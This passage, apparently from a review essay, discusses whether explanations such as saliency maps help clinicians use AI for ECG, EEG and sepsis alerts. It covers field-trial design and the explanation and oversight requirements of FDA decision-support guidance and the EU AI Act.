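Hospitals have long used software that reads ECGs by fixed rules, with a clinician checking the result. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 study in which 39% of such readings were wrong. Deep networks are now joining this software. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, describes a network from Bunkerhill Health, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that flags patients whose left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood per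 beat. Hospitals can now run it through another company's ECG platform. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays about $136 per assessment in 2026.

A saliency map beside this result would be hard to check, because human readers cannot see a weak ventricle on an ECG and there is no guideline on where to look. The doctor can check the result itself with a heart ultrasound, which shows whether the ventricle is weak regardless of what the network relied on. Sepsis has no single test of this kind, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, so an explanation might be more useful there.

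Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath (2026), in *Rewiring the brain*, judge automated EEG reading to be close to clinical use, but only as support for a supervising neurologist. Their main evidence is SCORE-AI, which in one multicentre test correctly identified 90% of normal EEGs, against 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. It found 86.7% of the abnormal ones, against 93.3% for the experts. These percentages would fit a test of 60 recordings, half of them normal. In that case, SCORE-AI classified five more normal EEGs correctly than the experts and two fewer abnormal ones. The test measured accuracy on stored recordings, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a neurologist works with the network every day.

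Models for arrhythmias in children are further behind. The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (Jia, Zhu and Lv, 2026) found that virtually no published model had gone through a prospective trial or a regulator's evaluation. In tests on stored data, neural networks have cut false alarms for slow heartbeats in newborn intensive care by about 36%. Up to 80% of bedside alarms there are false. If 80 of every 100 were false, a cut of that size might leave about 71 alarms, 51 of them false. Jia and colleagues found no prospective evidence that suppressing alarms improves babies' health, and they warn against treating saliency maps as a guarantee of safety.

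### Why field studies rarely isolate the explanation

No field study of a clinical time-series system appears to have varied the explanation alone, mainly because hospitals introduce a system as a package. TREWS came with training sessions, clinicians who championed it, a feedback button, and adjustments to suit each unit. It also replaced an alert that one physician called "irritating" for repeatedly prompting lactate tests. If care improved afterwards, any of these changes could be responsible, and the stars that explain its alerts are unlikely to be the main cause.

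Sample size is the other obstacle. If the stars lowered mortality among patients with sepsis from 14% to 13%, a trial would need about 18,000 such patients in each arm to detect the difference reliably. The five TREWS hospitals confirmed about 10,700 alerts in two years, so the trial would take them roughly seven years.

A trial with a more immediate outcome is feasible. The software could show the stars for a random half of alerts, and researchers could compare how quickly clinicians evaluated them. Detecting a rise from 53% to 56% in the share evaluated within an hour would take about 4,300 alerts per arm, which the same hospitals would produce in under seven months. To test whether evaluations were better as well as faster, reviewers who did not know which display the clinician had seen would have to decide which alerts were correct. The researchers could then count how often clinicians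 dismissed the false ones. Clinicians who saw both displays might carry over habits from one to the other, and assigning whole wards to a single display instead would require more alerts.

Despite these difficulties, field observation provides evidence that a laboratory cannot. The participants in Festor and colleagues' simulation knew that the dangerous doses would go to a mannequin. On a ward, a missed alert can lead to a death, and a false one can take a nurse away from another patient. Clinicians also change how they use a system over months, as the TREWS interviewees did when they learned its behaviour by watching it. Only observation in a working hospital can show that people ignore 87% of a system's alerts.

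### What US regulators ask for

The FDA's rules start from whether a piece of software is a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support software out of that category. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA interprets the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a device that records signals.
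2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

An ECG network does not meet the first condition, whatever it displays beside the result. The FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern, and software that measures it or detects an arrhythmia remains a device. An EEG network would presumably also fail, since it too analyses a signal from electrodes on the body. Vital signs can also form a pattern. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full document, includes an example of software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and the FDA treats this software as a device too.

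*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that sepsis alerts are devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support a decision that cannot wait. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people have no time to consider other information. The TREWS interviews support this reasoning, because clinicians had an explanation available but were too busy to study it.

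The FDA is more lenient with longer-range forecasts from health records. It does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the program meets the other conditions. It does intend to regulate a program that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours. A tool like RetainVis, which makes predictions months ahead, might therefore avoid regulation if users could review the basis of its forecasts.

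To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the data it needs, and their required quality
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, on which patients, and with what results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values

Most of this describes the model in general, but the last item concerns a single prediction. One of the FDA's examples goes further. In it, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because its users cannot see the key variables that influenced its recommendation. A list of starred measurements might fill that gap. But the FDA does not prescribe an attribution method or ask for a test of faithfulness, so a developer could satisfy the FDA's recommendation with a list that misrepresents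 the model.

The condition also applies only to software that developers want to keep outside device regulation. If software fails the condition, its developer can still sell it as a device under the FDA's device rules. The guidance is not binding, and developers may find other ways to let users review a recommendation. Its central assumption is that people who can review the basis of advice will rely on their own judgement. The experiment with biased X-ray models gave this little support, since clinicians who saw the fault highlighted still did much worse than clinicians without AI.

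In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine learning software that is a medical device. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. For deep networks, the logic is often unavailable. The principles are not binding and do not require an explanation of each prediction.

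### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for hospital AI have not yet begun. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For systems that are high-risk in their own right, they now begin on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in this second group, so the 2028 date should apply to most ECG networks and sepsis alerts. Systems that triage emergency patients are in the first group, so their duties begin in 2027. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, but the high-risk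 duties do not begin then.

Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must describe technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so a system without such means can still comply.

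Article 14 requires a system's design to allow the people who supervise it to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one example of what can help. A hospital could comply without a saliency map by providing training, a clear display of uncertainty and a way to reject the advice. Neither article requires an explanation of every prediction, or evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

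Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but a patient with an abnormal ECG will seldom be able to use it. The right covers only decisions based on systems from the Act's stand-alone list, so it would apply to an emergency triage system but not to an ECG network that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even where the right applies, the hospital would have to explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, which is different from showing which heartbeat a network relied on.
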